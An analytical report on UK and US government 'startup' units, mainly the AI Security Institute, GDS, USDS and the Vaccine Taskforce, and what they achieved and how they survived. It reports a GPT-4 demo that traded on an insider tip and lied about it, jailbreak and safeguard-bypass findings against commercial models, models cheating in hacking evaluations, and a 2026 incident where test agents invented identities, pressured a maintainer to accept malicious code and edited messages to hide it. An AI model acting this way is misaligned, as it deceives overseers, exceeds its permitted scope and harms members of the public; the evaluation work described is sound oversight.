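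A more basic objection is that some of these jobs are not temporary. The Commission wants departments to hold a full competition for posts filled by temporary appointment as soon as they can. In 2023 the Taskforce could plausibly argue that it had no time for one, but the Institute is now a permanent body with funding until 2030, and it will go on needing a head of alignment. The earliest of the two-year appointments on the 2025 list should end around April 2027, which gives the Institute plenty of time to prepare a competition.

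## What the units achieved, and how far the form explains it

By 2026 the Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but headcount does not show whether AI has become safer. Activity, such as hiring people and running tests, is easy to document, and outsiders can at least inspect products such as software and reports. Ministers were paying for effects, such as a company repairing a weak safeguard or a better decision because somebody in government understood the technology. Those are much harder to prove, for the three older units as well as for the Institute.

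### The first eleven months

After 11 weeks the Frontier AI Taskforce had a seven-member advisory board and partnerships with four outside organisations, but these were only preparation. Its first work for an audience was a set of ten-minute demonstrations for the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, covering misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In one, Apollo Research set up GPT-4 as an automated share trader at an invented company. The model received an illegal tip about a merger, traded on it, and then denied to its manager that it had done so.

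The Taskforce hoped to raise awareness, and it is hard to tell whether it did. At the summit, 28 countries signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from AI, but diplomats had negotiated the text beforehand.

By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before their release. In his progress report that May, Hogarth confirmed that the Institute had completed such a test on one frontier model, but he did not name the model or give the results. That spring the Institute released Inspect, a free software library that lets testers set tasks for different models and score the answers.

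On 20 May the Institute published its first results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which covered five models already in public use. According to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), several models did about as well as people with PhD-level training on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions. Several also solved simple hacking exercises for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The Institute labelled the models with colours instead of names, so a hospital or a bank could not use the results to choose a safer product.

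Going from one researcher to published tests in 11 months was fast for a government. Inspect was probably a more important product of that year than the tests. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reported in November 2024 that other governments and some leading AI developers were using it, but gave no numbers. Outside evidence also suggests that Inspect is useful, since METR (formerly ARC Evals) gave up its own testing platform and switched to it.

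### More than 30 models and a report on trends

The Institute evaluated 16 models in its first year and more than 30 in total by the end of 2025. These totals are at best a rough measure of its work, because an evaluation can mean hundreds of automated questions, a long attack by human experts, or a trial in which some volunteers get help from a model and others do not.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, sets out the findings from two years of testing. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 per cent of the hacking tasks that someone with under a year's experience could do. Two years later they completed about half. In another study, people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one, compared with those who used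 only the internet.

A 4.7-fold increase in the odds of success means a smaller increase in the success rate. If, for example, 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54 per cent. This would still be a large effect, about 2.7 times the internet group's rate. The confidence interval for the odds ratio was wide, from 2.8 to 7.9. The task was also to write a protocol, which is easier than carrying one out.

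The figure that ministers liked best was about how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards. The Institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, and found one in every system they tried. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

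That was too generous, because the comparison covers only two models and one subject, biological misuse, which companies defend unusually well. The 10-minute attack also used a weakness that was already public. The Institute found that basic jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems, and that more capable models were not generally harder to break.

The findings also went out of date quickly. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that by May 2026 the doubling had sped up and recent models had exceeded the earlier trend. In July the Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, which makes some of the scores harder to interpret.

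The reports themselves are good. They give methods, error margins and warnings about what the tests leave out, and the Institute did not present them as a forecast. The government also rightly added that controlled tests do not measure real-world risk.

### What the developers changed

The best evidence of an effect comes from two companies. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, the Institute tried to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor users. The testers looked for ways past the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week.

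The Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules or to further training of its filters. One vulnerability would have let users put harmful material into the product, or get it out, without setting off the moderation system. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

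Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) similarly reports that government testers could bypass an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched the flaw. Another attack hid harmful exchanges in a code so effectively that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of fixing the one fault. But Anthropic did not separate the British findings from those of the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the Institute's share of the credit is unclear.

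Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative, and the AI Security Institute's own statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, left the details to them. Still, the companies described specific faults in their own products, and a purely promotional account would have been vaguer. The Institute's tests therefore seem to have changed several widely used systems.

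It is less certain how much safer this made anyone. OpenAI also had more than 5,000 hours of testing from other campaigns, which might have found some of the same weaknesses. New models bring new weaknesses. In the spring of 2026, according to The Indian Express, the Institute's testers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's latest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking advice from it. A company can also receive a warning and release the model anyway, as ministers heard in the Lords that June.

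*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the Institute and the security company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. The figure appears to count successful attacks on about two dozen models in a public competition, so it cannot be the number of separate faults to fix.

The Institute's effect on government is harder to see. Beaumont lists exercises and briefings that prepared national security teams for new AI abilities, but outsiders cannot judge these. Geoffrey Irving's account of the Seoul Commitments is more specific, but he worked at the Institute. In their anniversary article, Ilott and Leung called the government's plan to establish the Institute in law a critical step. Two years later Parliament had not passed such a law, so the Institute's closeness to ministers had not been enough to get it the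 powers its leaders wanted.

The department did not have a good way of measuring any of this either. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 had a single indicator for its goal of making technology trustworthy, which was the percentage of adults who said they had met potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the previous four weeks. That percentage would be much the same if the Institute doubled in size or closed. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, could study whether the Institute gives value for money. NAO's *Science and innovation* lists an audit of DSIT's accounts and work on the department's investment in research, but apparently no such study.

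### An evaluation that reached the open internet

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that AI agents in a hacking exercise had spent three days acting against real people. The Institute's *Incident Report* counted 19 such actions in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

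In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and the Institute found no resulting harm.

The testers had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters so that they could see everything the models could do. The Institute had accepted the risk of this setup with weaker models and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise while it ran. Some faulty instructions also led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the rules.

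The Institute suggested that it existed to uncover just this kind of behaviour. That is partly fair, since seven months earlier the government had said that no model in its tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. But the Institute discovered the behaviour by accident, after the agents had already approached members of the public. Its response deserves more credit. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and the Institute published a frank account in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. By the start of October it had tightened its controls enough to resume most evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

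It also planned an independent review by METR. METR knows the subject as well as anybody, but it was one of the Taskforce's first partners in 2023, so it is not a complete outsider.

The incident shows that a testing body can create risks as well as find them, and a count of the models it has tested leaves those risks out. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents that summer, so the incident does not show that a startup inside government is careless.

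### GOV.UK and Verify

GDS's best product was GOV.UK, which people still use every day. GDS estimated that replacing departments' own websites with it saved around £60 million a year. The figure is fairly believable because the government did stop paying for the old sites.

The savings that GDS claimed from its spending controls were much larger, at £1.3 billion over the five years to April 2016, but less certain, because they depend on what departments would have spent without the controls. A department that expects GDS to cut its plans has a reason to ask for too much, and some bad projects would have collapsed anyway.

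In 2017 the NAO concluded that GDS had changed the government's approach to technology. But it found that digital transformation had a mixed record across departments and had not changed services enough to cut costs further while still meeting people's needs. Many new websites sat on top of old computer systems and old ways of working. The NAO also warned that GDS risked taking on too much, with unclear lines of responsibility.

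GDS's most expensive disappointment was Verify, a single way for people to prove their identity online. A user chose a private company, such as the Post Office or Experian, which checked who they were and vouched for them to the government. In 2019 the NAO compared the results with GDS's plans:

| Measure | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million by February 2019 |
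| People who tried to verify their identity and succeeded | 90% | 48% |
| Government services using it | 46 by March 2018 | 19 by February 2019 |
| Estimated benefits, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million |

By December 2018 the scheme had cost at least £154 million, or about £43 for each person who had signed up. The government's projects authority had recommended closing it that summer. The NAO blamed optimism and a failure to set clear objectives, and found it difficult to justify the repeated decisions to continue.

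Verify's successor, GOV.UK One Login, now has about 12 million accounts, according to DSIT. Not every account involves an identity check, so comparing that figure with Verify's user numbers slightly overstates One Login's success, but it has clearly done better.

### The US Digital Service and the Vaccine Taskforce

Some of USDS's projects had measurable results. In 2016 its branch at the Pentagon invited outside hackers to attack several of the military's public websites and paid them for each weakness they found. They found 138 valid ones. The programme cost about $150,000, and the defence secretary, Ash Carter, estimated that an ordinary security audit would have cost more than $1 million.

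USDS was worse at measuring its overall performance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed it in August 2016. By then USDS had worked on 13 projects at 11 agencies. The managers the auditors surveyed were generally satisfied, which is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because most of them had wanted the help to begin with. The auditors also found that some of USDS's goals did not describe a result for the public, and that it had set performance measures for only one goal. They concluded that this made it difficult to hold the unit to account.

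The Vaccine Taskforce had a much better record. By December 2020 it had contracts for up to 267 million doses of five vaccines, according to the NAO. On 8 December Britain became the first country to give the Pfizer vaccine outside a trial. In 2022 the NAO judged that the wider vaccination programme had secured early supplies and reached most of the population at unprecedented speed. Health officials estimated that vaccines had prevented nearly 128,000 deaths in England by late September 2021.

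This is the strongest evidence of an effect for any of the four units, but not every life saved can be credited to the Vaccine Taskforce. Without it Britain would still have bought vaccines, only later or in smaller amounts. The European Union, which bought through the European Commission and a committee of member states, offers a rough comparison. By the end of March 2021 Britain had given about 50 doses per 100 people and the EU about 17, but by that autumn Portugal and Spain had vaccinated larger shares of their people than Britain. The Taskforce therefore gained Britain some months at most, though these fell during a deadly winter wave.

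Other factors contributed to the early lead. The British regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine almost three weeks before the EU did, the NHS could contact nearly everyone through their GP, and officials delayed second doses so that more people could have a first.

### How much the form explains

Ministers use startups inside government for urgent jobs that they care about, and give those jobs money and attention that would help any team. The successes of GOV.UK, the vaccines and the Institute's tests therefore do not by themselves show that the form works. A fair test would compare them with the results of every unit that had similar advantages, including those that nobody now holds up as a model.

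The government created NHS Test and Trace in May 2020, weeks after the Vaccine Taskforce. Its head, Dido Harding, came from business and had direct access to the prime minister. It had a budget of £37 billion over two years and hired many consultants. It built a very large testing capacity, but in October 2021 the Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded that it had not achieved its main objective of breaking chains of transmission and letting people return to a more normal life.

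Results also varied widely within GDS, mostly because the tasks differed. GOV.UK and Verify had similar staff and, for several years, the same leaders. GDS could build GOV.UK itself and had the authority to move departments onto it. But Verify needed private companies to check people's identities and departments to adopt the system, and the tax authority preferred to keep its own. Direct access to a powerful minister helped less when so many other organisations had to do the work.

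Money and talent are another possible explanation. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of an old measurement agency and had about $10 million for 2026, an eighth of the Institute's planned £60 million a year. Yet in July 2025 its testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined these with a trick that hijacked the agent to take over the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A few very good people with access to the product were enough to find them, but this is only one finding, and a team that small could not have tested as many models as the Institute.

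Defenders of the form can reply that the structure was how the government got the talent, so it makes no sense to ask which mattered more. The Prime Minister's backing, an outside chair whom researchers trusted and a budget that was already available brought in specialists whom DSIT had lacked. Defenders can also discount the example of Test and Trace, which had thousands of staff and contractors and was nothing like a startup.

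The reply is persuasive about speed, since DSIT's normal recruitment is unlikely to have produced a working test team by spring 2024. But it also narrows the claim for the form, because it suggests that a startup inside government suits jobs that a small group of experts can mostly do themselves, such as choosing vaccines or attacking a chatbot. The form offers much less to a minister who wants to change how every department works.

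The Institute's success is also hard to define, because it has no equivalent of vaccine doses to count. If nobody uses AI to make a biological weapon in the next five years, the Institute may have helped to prevent it, or nobody may have been close to doing it. Its test results are ambiguous too, since a rise in dangerous abilities is bad news about AI but does not mean that the Institute is failing.

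The Institute could still measure more than it does. It could publish how many serious weaknesses it reports to each company and how many the company fixes before release. It could also record how long its experts need to break a product's safeguards at the start and end of each collaboration. Companies might object to the publicity, but the Institute could combine their figures. Parliament would then have better evidence than the number of models tested.

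## What happened when the first sponsors left

By July 2024, all four politicians who had sponsored these units had left the offices that made their support useful. One unit had already closed, and another would soon be doing a completely different job.

| Unit | Sponsor | Sponsor left office | Position of the unit in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDS | Francis Maude | May 2015 | In the culture and digital department, its third home |
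| USDS | Barack Obama | January 2017 | The US DOGE Service since January 2025 |
| Vaccine Taskforce | Boris Johnson | September 2022 | Closed since September 2022 |
| The Taskforce, now the Institute | Rishi Sunak | July 2024 | Testing AI models from the Cabinet Office |

### GDS after Francis Maude

Maude, who had spent five years fighting other departments on behalf of GDS, left the Cabinet Office at the May 2015 election. His successor, Matt Hancock, spoke warmly of GDS but had not fought for it in the same way. That August Mike Bracken announced that he was leaving. Within about six months of the election GDS had also lost many of the other people who had built it, including Bracken's deputy, Tom Loosemore, and the heads of design, strategy and user research. Several of them joined Bracken at the Co-operative Group.

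The government had not turned against GDS, and that November the Treasury gave it the £450 million settlement. But its standing was uncertain. In *welcome to GDS 2.0?*, Flood (2016) recalled speculation that the Conservatives, who had governed without a coalition partner since 2015, did not really understand GDS. He therefore saw a vote of confidence in the September 2016 announcement by a new minister, Ben Gummer, that GDS would take over the Digital Academy, a training school at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). GDS's new head, Kevin Cunnington, had set up the academy while at DWP, according to Computer Weekly's *GDS takes over DWP Digital Academy and gets ‘national presence’*. Taking over the academy made GDS bigger but did not help it refuse departments' plans.

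GDS also began to use its spending controls more gently. From about 2017 it increasingly reviewed a department's plans for the next year or more together, instead of ruling on each project as it came up. This was sensible in some ways, because advice is more useful before a department has chosen a supplier, but much of GDS's influence had come from being able to stop a project at an awkward moment. Maude reviewed the system for the government in 2020 and argued for firmer central controls, though he was not a neutral judge because he had created the system.

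GDS then began to lose functions. In April 2018 responsibility for data sharing, data ethics, open data and data governance moved to the culture department (ministerial statement, Parallel Parliament, 2018). Computing's *Key GDS functions 'transferred' from Cabinet Office to DCMS* called this an "evisceration" that followed a turf war. The word somewhat overstates the loss, since GDS kept GOV.UK and the spending controls.

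GDS lost the controls three years later, in early 2021, when the government created the Central Digital and Data Office and moved scores of GDS staff into it. PublicTechnology's *Scores of GDS staff moved to new Central Digital and Data Office* reported that the new office took over strategy, spending controls and the Service Standard, by then a list of 14 rules. GDS could now concentrate on products such as GOV.UK and the sign-in system that became One Login. However, it could no longer require anyone to use them, because that power had moved to an office that did not build products.

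Rainer Kattel and Ville Takala's *Dynamic capabilities in the public sector* (2021) uses GDS as a case study. A dynamic capability, a term from business research, is an organisation's ability to change its skills and routines as circumstances change, as distinct from its ability to do its present job well. The distinction helps to explain GDS's later history. GDS went on running GOV.UK competently under every minister, but it became much worse at getting departments to adopt anything new. The United Nations ranked Britain first in the world for digital government in 2016, fourth in 2018 and seventh in 2020. Such rankings are crude, and Britain could fall simply because other countries improved, but they are consistent with GDS's weakening influence.

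Labour moved both bodies to DSIT in July 2024. The following January, the technology secretary announced an enlarged GDS (Kyle, 2025), which reunited the old GDS with the Central Digital and Data Office and added the Incubator for AI (a team that builds AI tools for the civil service), the Geospatial Commission and part of a responsible technology unit.

The enlarged GDS had more staff and a broader remit than it had under Bracken, but Trendall pointed out that it no longer had the Cabinet Office's authority behind it. When asked whether GDS could still push changes through other departments from DSIT, Kyle said it could, but "we're doing it a different way".

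It also had trouble keeping experienced people. Computer Weekly's *Can the government's new digital broom sweep the civil service clean* listed the government's chief digital officer, its chief data officer and the head of the Incubator for AI among those who left in 2024 and early 2025. Computer Weekly later wrote that DSIT had struggled throughout its three years with interim leaders and weak support from other departments.

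When Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026, GDS went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026) shows GDS split between two directors general. One runs products such as GOV.UK and One Login, and the other leads digital transformation across government. This looks rather like the 2021 split, although both officials at least answer to the same permanent secretary.

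GDS still calls itself the digital centre of government, but MPs are less sure who leads. According to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), ministers did not respond to the committee's proposal for a chief digital officer with the rank of permanent secretary. They said they could not publish departments' yearly spending on digital transformation because the government's financial systems cannot produce the figures. Maude's controls had depended on somebody at the centre knowing what departments planned to spend.

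### How USDS became the US DOGE Service

USDS got through its first change of president surprisingly well. Mikey Dickerson left with Obama in January 2017, but Donald Trump kept the unit, and Matt Cutts, another former Google engineer, took charge. Its teams kept working on projects such as the website veterans use to claim benefits, which neither party wanted to be seen cutting. The unit then served Joe Biden for four years.

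On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed an executive order that renamed it the United States DOGE Service. DOGE stood for Department of Government Efficiency, which was really a campaign led by Elon Musk to cut spending and staff. The new name conveniently kept the old initials. Under the order:

- the unit left the Office of Management and Budget, and its head reported to the White House chief of staff
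- a temporary organisation would work alongside it until 4 July 2026
- each agency had to set up a DOGE team of at least four people
- agency heads had to give the service full access to their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed

Trump could do all this in a day because USDS had little basis in law. Obama's staff had created it by administrative decision. Congress had funded it but had never passed a law defining its purpose, and presidents can reorganise their own office largely as they like.

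USDS was also worth taking over. It had a budget, a quick way to hire people and engineers already working on agencies' systems. It had previously needed agencies to invite it in, but the order required them to cooperate. Its designers had put it close to the president so that agencies would take its help seriously, but a president with a different aim could use the same position to send in people the agencies feared.

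Most of the original staff soon left. The day after the inauguration, visitors interviewed them about their skills and, according to some staff, their politics. In mid-February the administration dismissed about 40 people. On 25 February another 21 engineers, designers and managers, about a third of those who remained, resigned together. They wrote that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or dismantle public services.

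The unit's closeness to the president also made it harder for outsiders to examine. The administration argued that the service only advised him and was therefore exempt from freedom of information law. Campaigners sued, and a federal judge disagreed with the administration in March 2025, but that June the Supreme Court restricted the evidence the campaigners could demand while the case continued.

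The government closed 18F, a sister team of USDS, altogether. 18F was part of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, and no law had established it either. On the night of 1 March 2025, officials emailed its roughly 90 staff to say their jobs were being cut. Its distance from the White House evidently did not protect it, and may even have made it easier to close, because 18F offered Musk's people much less than USDS did.

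Musk left DOGE at the end of May 2025, and that November the government's personnel chief, Scott Kupor, told Reuters that it no longer existed as a centralised entity. The executive order set 4 July 2026 as the end of the temporary organisation but gave no end date for the renamed US DOGE Service, which could therefore still exist on paper in late 2026 with hardly anybody who had worked there under Obama or Biden.

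Meanwhile the administration found that it still needed technologists. In August 2025 it created a National Design Studio to improve federal websites, and in December it announced a US Tech Force of about 1,000 people on two-year terms. Both sound a lot like USDS. The government had recently dismissed people who did this work and now had to recruit again, and some of the best candidates were probably wary of applying.

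### The end of the Vaccine Taskforce

The Vaccine Taskforce closed in the month Boris Johnson left Downing Street, probably by coincidence. Ministers had always meant it to be temporary, and by 2022 the country had plenty of vaccines. The UK Health Security Agency took over buying COVID-19 vaccines, and the Office for Life Sciences, a small government unit that works with the medicines industry, took on much of the taskforce's other work.

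Kate Bingham complained more about the government failing to keep what it had learned than about the unit ending. In a lecture at Oxford in November 2021 she argued that Whitehall had too few people with scientific, industrial and commercial experience, and that officials worried more about procedure than results. A year later she told MPs that the government was letting its preparations for another pandemic lapse, and that she had begun to think this was deliberate. Clive Dix, who followed her as interim chair, complained that ministers had dismantled the team and ignored his advice about what should replace it.

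They had some evidence for this. The government had put more than £200 million into a vaccine manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire meant to protect Britain in a future emergency. In 2022 it sold the unfinished centre to Catalent, an American company, which later stopped work on the site.

But the government still arranged for future vaccine supply. In December 2022 it signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which agreed to build a British factory that could make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. Bingham and Dix were also defending their own work, and a standing team of vaccine buyers would have had little to buy in most years.

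Their strongest point is that a contract or a final report cannot preserve much of what Bingham's specialists knew, such as which companies could make what and whom to call when something went wrong. The government could have kept a small permanent group that ran regular exercises and maintained a list of specialists willing to return, which would have cost very little compared with the vaccines.

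### The Institute under Sunak, Starmer and Burnham

Sunak turned the Taskforce into the Institute eight months before he lost office, so Labour inherited an organisation with staff, agreements with AI companies and research under way. A taskforce that had existed mainly to prepare for Sunak's summit would have been easy to close. Keir Starmer's government kept the Institute and its chair.

It also planned to give the Institute more independence. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and to turn the Institute into an arm's-length body. Arm's-length bodies are public organisations that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. An Act of Parliament guarantees the independence of some, while others are separate only for administrative convenience.

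Parliament never passed the law. On 14 July 2026, eight days before the government announced DSIT's closure, DSIT (2026) published a list of the bodies attached to it. The list included the Met Office, the research funding agency ARIA and the Copyright Tribunal, but not the Institute, which was still part of the department. Its director therefore reported through the same chain of officials as the head of any policy team.

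In February 2025 ministers changed the Institute's name and focus, which they could do without asking Parliament. The timing suggests that they were thinking of the Trump administration, to which "security" was easier to defend than "safety". Three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked excessive regulation.

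Kyle (2025) described the practical changes in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, including those that anyone can download. Kyle also wrote that models might be dangerous even if no criminal misused them, so the change of name did not mean the Institute had stopped working on the risk of losing control of AI.

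It did drop bias from its original plan. Kyle told MPs this was because other DSIT programmes dealt with it. That division of labour was reasonable while DSIT existed, but the government abolished the department 17 months later.

The July 2026 reorganisation moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office and placed it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also contains 10 Downing Street. Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT a mistake. She wrote that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in lost productivity, new IT and salary alignment, and that DSIT had only just recovered from being set up.

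Her argument is strongest for GDS, which lost another institutional home, and weaker for the Institute, which gained one closer to the Prime Minister. By the end of November the Institute's leaders were writing directly to Burnham about the risks of AI systems that could improve themselves, and he asked them to publish de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The page that carried the letter still described the Institute as part of DSIT, apparently because it had not been updated.

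Burnham then gave the Institute a larger role. According to 10 Downing Street, it will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting and offer its expertise to other countries. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. His backing is useful to the Institute, but it also ties the Institute's work to another prime minister's summit, much as the Taskforce's first months were tied to Sunak's.

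### The 2026 AI Taskforce

Burnham's new AI unit has a much broader job than the Institute. According to the government's press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the unit directs AI strategy, is responsible for spreading AI through the public sector, and is supposed to produce growth "across the country". In effect, it has taken up the half of the April 2023 plan that the first Taskforce abandoned.

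The press release also claims that AI will be at the centre of government for the first time. This is an exaggeration, since Ian Hogarth already reported to the Prime Minister in 2023 and the Incubator for AI was in the Cabinet Office until 2024.

Patrick Vallance chairs the unit and reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it politically and attends cabinet. Its officials report to both Narayan and the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service, and they work alongside the first secretary of state, Louise Haigh. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott, who had directed the 2023 Taskforce, had been chosen as the unit's senior official. The unit has plenty of access to power, but it is less obvious who decides when Vallance, Narayan and Romeo disagree.

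Ministers again named the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. The press release says Vallance is best known for leading it, but he proposed it and Bingham ran it. The comparison is weak because ministers set the new unit no target as clear as buying vaccines. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) noted that the government had given few details of the unit's remit, and the launch announcement mentioned neither a budget nor any power to give departments orders.

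Coleman and Lawrence propose that the unit should be able to direct the energy and housing ministries on matters that hold up data centres, and that it should publish a target for Britain's computing capacity within six months. The target would give the unit something measurable to achieve. The proposal would also start immediate fights with departments that have their own ministers, budgets and legal duties, which Coleman and Lawrence openly accept. Without the power to direct departments, the unit will have to persuade them to change, which GDS struggled to do even with the spending controls.

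The reorganisation has made that harder in one respect. The AI minister is responsible for getting the civil service to use AI, but Dunlop points out that GDS and the Incubator for AI are in another department. DCMS's management chart also shows a government chief AI officer inside GDS. A hospital or tax office that wants help with an AI project could reasonably go to either department.

The first few months have produced more announcements than evidence of results. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said that he and two other ministers would lead an urgent effort to use the newest AI models to find weaknesses in government computer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Officials had already found more than 400 software flaws this way in a series of internal events, but a cyber security team ran those events, not the 2026 AI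 Taskforce. That same month, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its AI rules should go and which risks they should cover.

Burnham's new cabinet committee might help by making decisions quickly, as the Vaccine Taskforce's panel of ministers did, if it meets often and Burnham is willing to overrule people. But cabinet committees can be slow, because each department usually wants to comment on a proposal before ministers discuss it.

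### What helped the units survive

Support from more than one party helped the Institute. A Conservative prime minister created it, and two Labour prime ministers kept it. When newspapers reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld a model from British testers, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Ilott and Henry de Zoete both worked for Sunak in Downing Street and now hold senior AI posts under Labour.

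GDS also had support from several parties but still declined. Its opponents were departments that resented its controls, and those departments remained whoever won the election. The Institute has been luckier in this respect, because its work gives other departments information and rarely stops them from doing anything.

A permanent task also matters, but the next government has to recognise it. The Vaccine Taskforce had done most of its job by the time it closed, while the Institute's job never finishes because companies keep releasing more capable models. USDS also had a permanent task, since government software always needs repair, but Trump gave the unit a different one.

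A government unit is harder to close when outsiders use what it provides. No minister could switch off GOV.UK, so every reorganisation of GDS had to leave somebody running it. Similarly, the General Services Administration closed 18F but kept Login.gov, which 18F had helped to start and which millions of people use to reach federal services. The Institute's users are fewer but influential, and include other governments, researchers and some of the AI companies. techUK, the industry's trade association, recounts in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it asked for more money for the Institute before the October 2026 Budget. Industries rarely lobby for a bigger inspector, and the companies might stop doing so if the Institute gained the power to block their products.

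Having users does not protect a service that has become a partisan issue. USDS and 18F helped build Direct File, a free government website for filing tax returns. Americans filed nearly 300,000 returns with it in 2025. Tax software companies and many Republicans opposed it, and the Trump administration dropped it for the following year.

None of the four units had its own law, so their histories cannot show directly how much one would have helped. ARIA, by comparison, has an Act of Parliament that sets out its purpose and prevents ministers from dissolving it by order in its first ten years. The July 2026 reorganisation could change the department responsible for ARIA but not its purpose. But a law gives weaker protection if a government is willing to ignore the law's purpose. Congress had recognised the US Agency for International Development in a 1998 statute, and the Trump administration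 still dismantled it within six months.

British governments usually control the Commons and can change a law they dislike, but they have to publish a bill, defend it and win votes in both Houses. Kyle changed the Institute's stated focus in February 2025 with only an announcement, and Burnham moved it in July 2026 with a fact sheet. The same freedom let Sunak build the Taskforce in a few months, and a future prime minister could use it to assign the Institute's testers to other work.

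## Copying the form in other bureaucracies

Other governments copied GDS several years before the Institute existed, so the copies of GDS have had more time to succeed or fail. Australia and Canada are the most useful cases because both took GDS as a model and their ministers, like Britain's, answer to parliament for their own departments.

### Australia's Digital Transformation Office

In January 2015 Australia's prime minister, Tony Abbott, announced a small team of developers, designers and researchers to put government services online. He said in *Establishment of a Digital Transformation Office* (2015) that it would "operate more like a start-up than a traditional government agency". An interim office started work after the announcement, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Interim Digital Transformation Office* (2015), and the government did not have to pass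 an Act first.

The office's sponsor was Malcolm Turnbull, then the communications minister. Paul Shetler came from GDS to run it that July and reported directly to Turnbull, according to iTnews' *Paul Shetler quits the DTA*. In September Turnbull replaced Abbott as prime minister and took the office with him into the prime minister's department, as GovTech Review's *PM to keep hold of Digital Transformation Office* reported. GDS had managed with a more junior sponsor.

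Shetler copied GDS closely. He adopted its standard for new online services and began a single government website, GOV.AU. Nerida O'Loughlin, who later led the agency that replaced the office, credited it with six rebuilt services and a successful online marketplace where businesses could sell technology to the government. Burton (2016), in *Down one digital evangelist*, reported her praise but judged that the office had struggled to make progress on its main projects. The big departments in Canberra did not want direction from a small unit that had hired many of its designers and developers in Sydney, and many agencies did not take part in the plan for a central website. Shetler also criticised their existing websites in public, which probably made them less willing to cooperate.

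The office could not stop a department's IT project, the power that had made GDS hard to ignore. It depended on Turnbull to overrule his colleagues. When he became prime minister, he had more power to do so but much less time for the office's work. Francis Maude, by contrast, had made fighting departments over technology a large part of his job.

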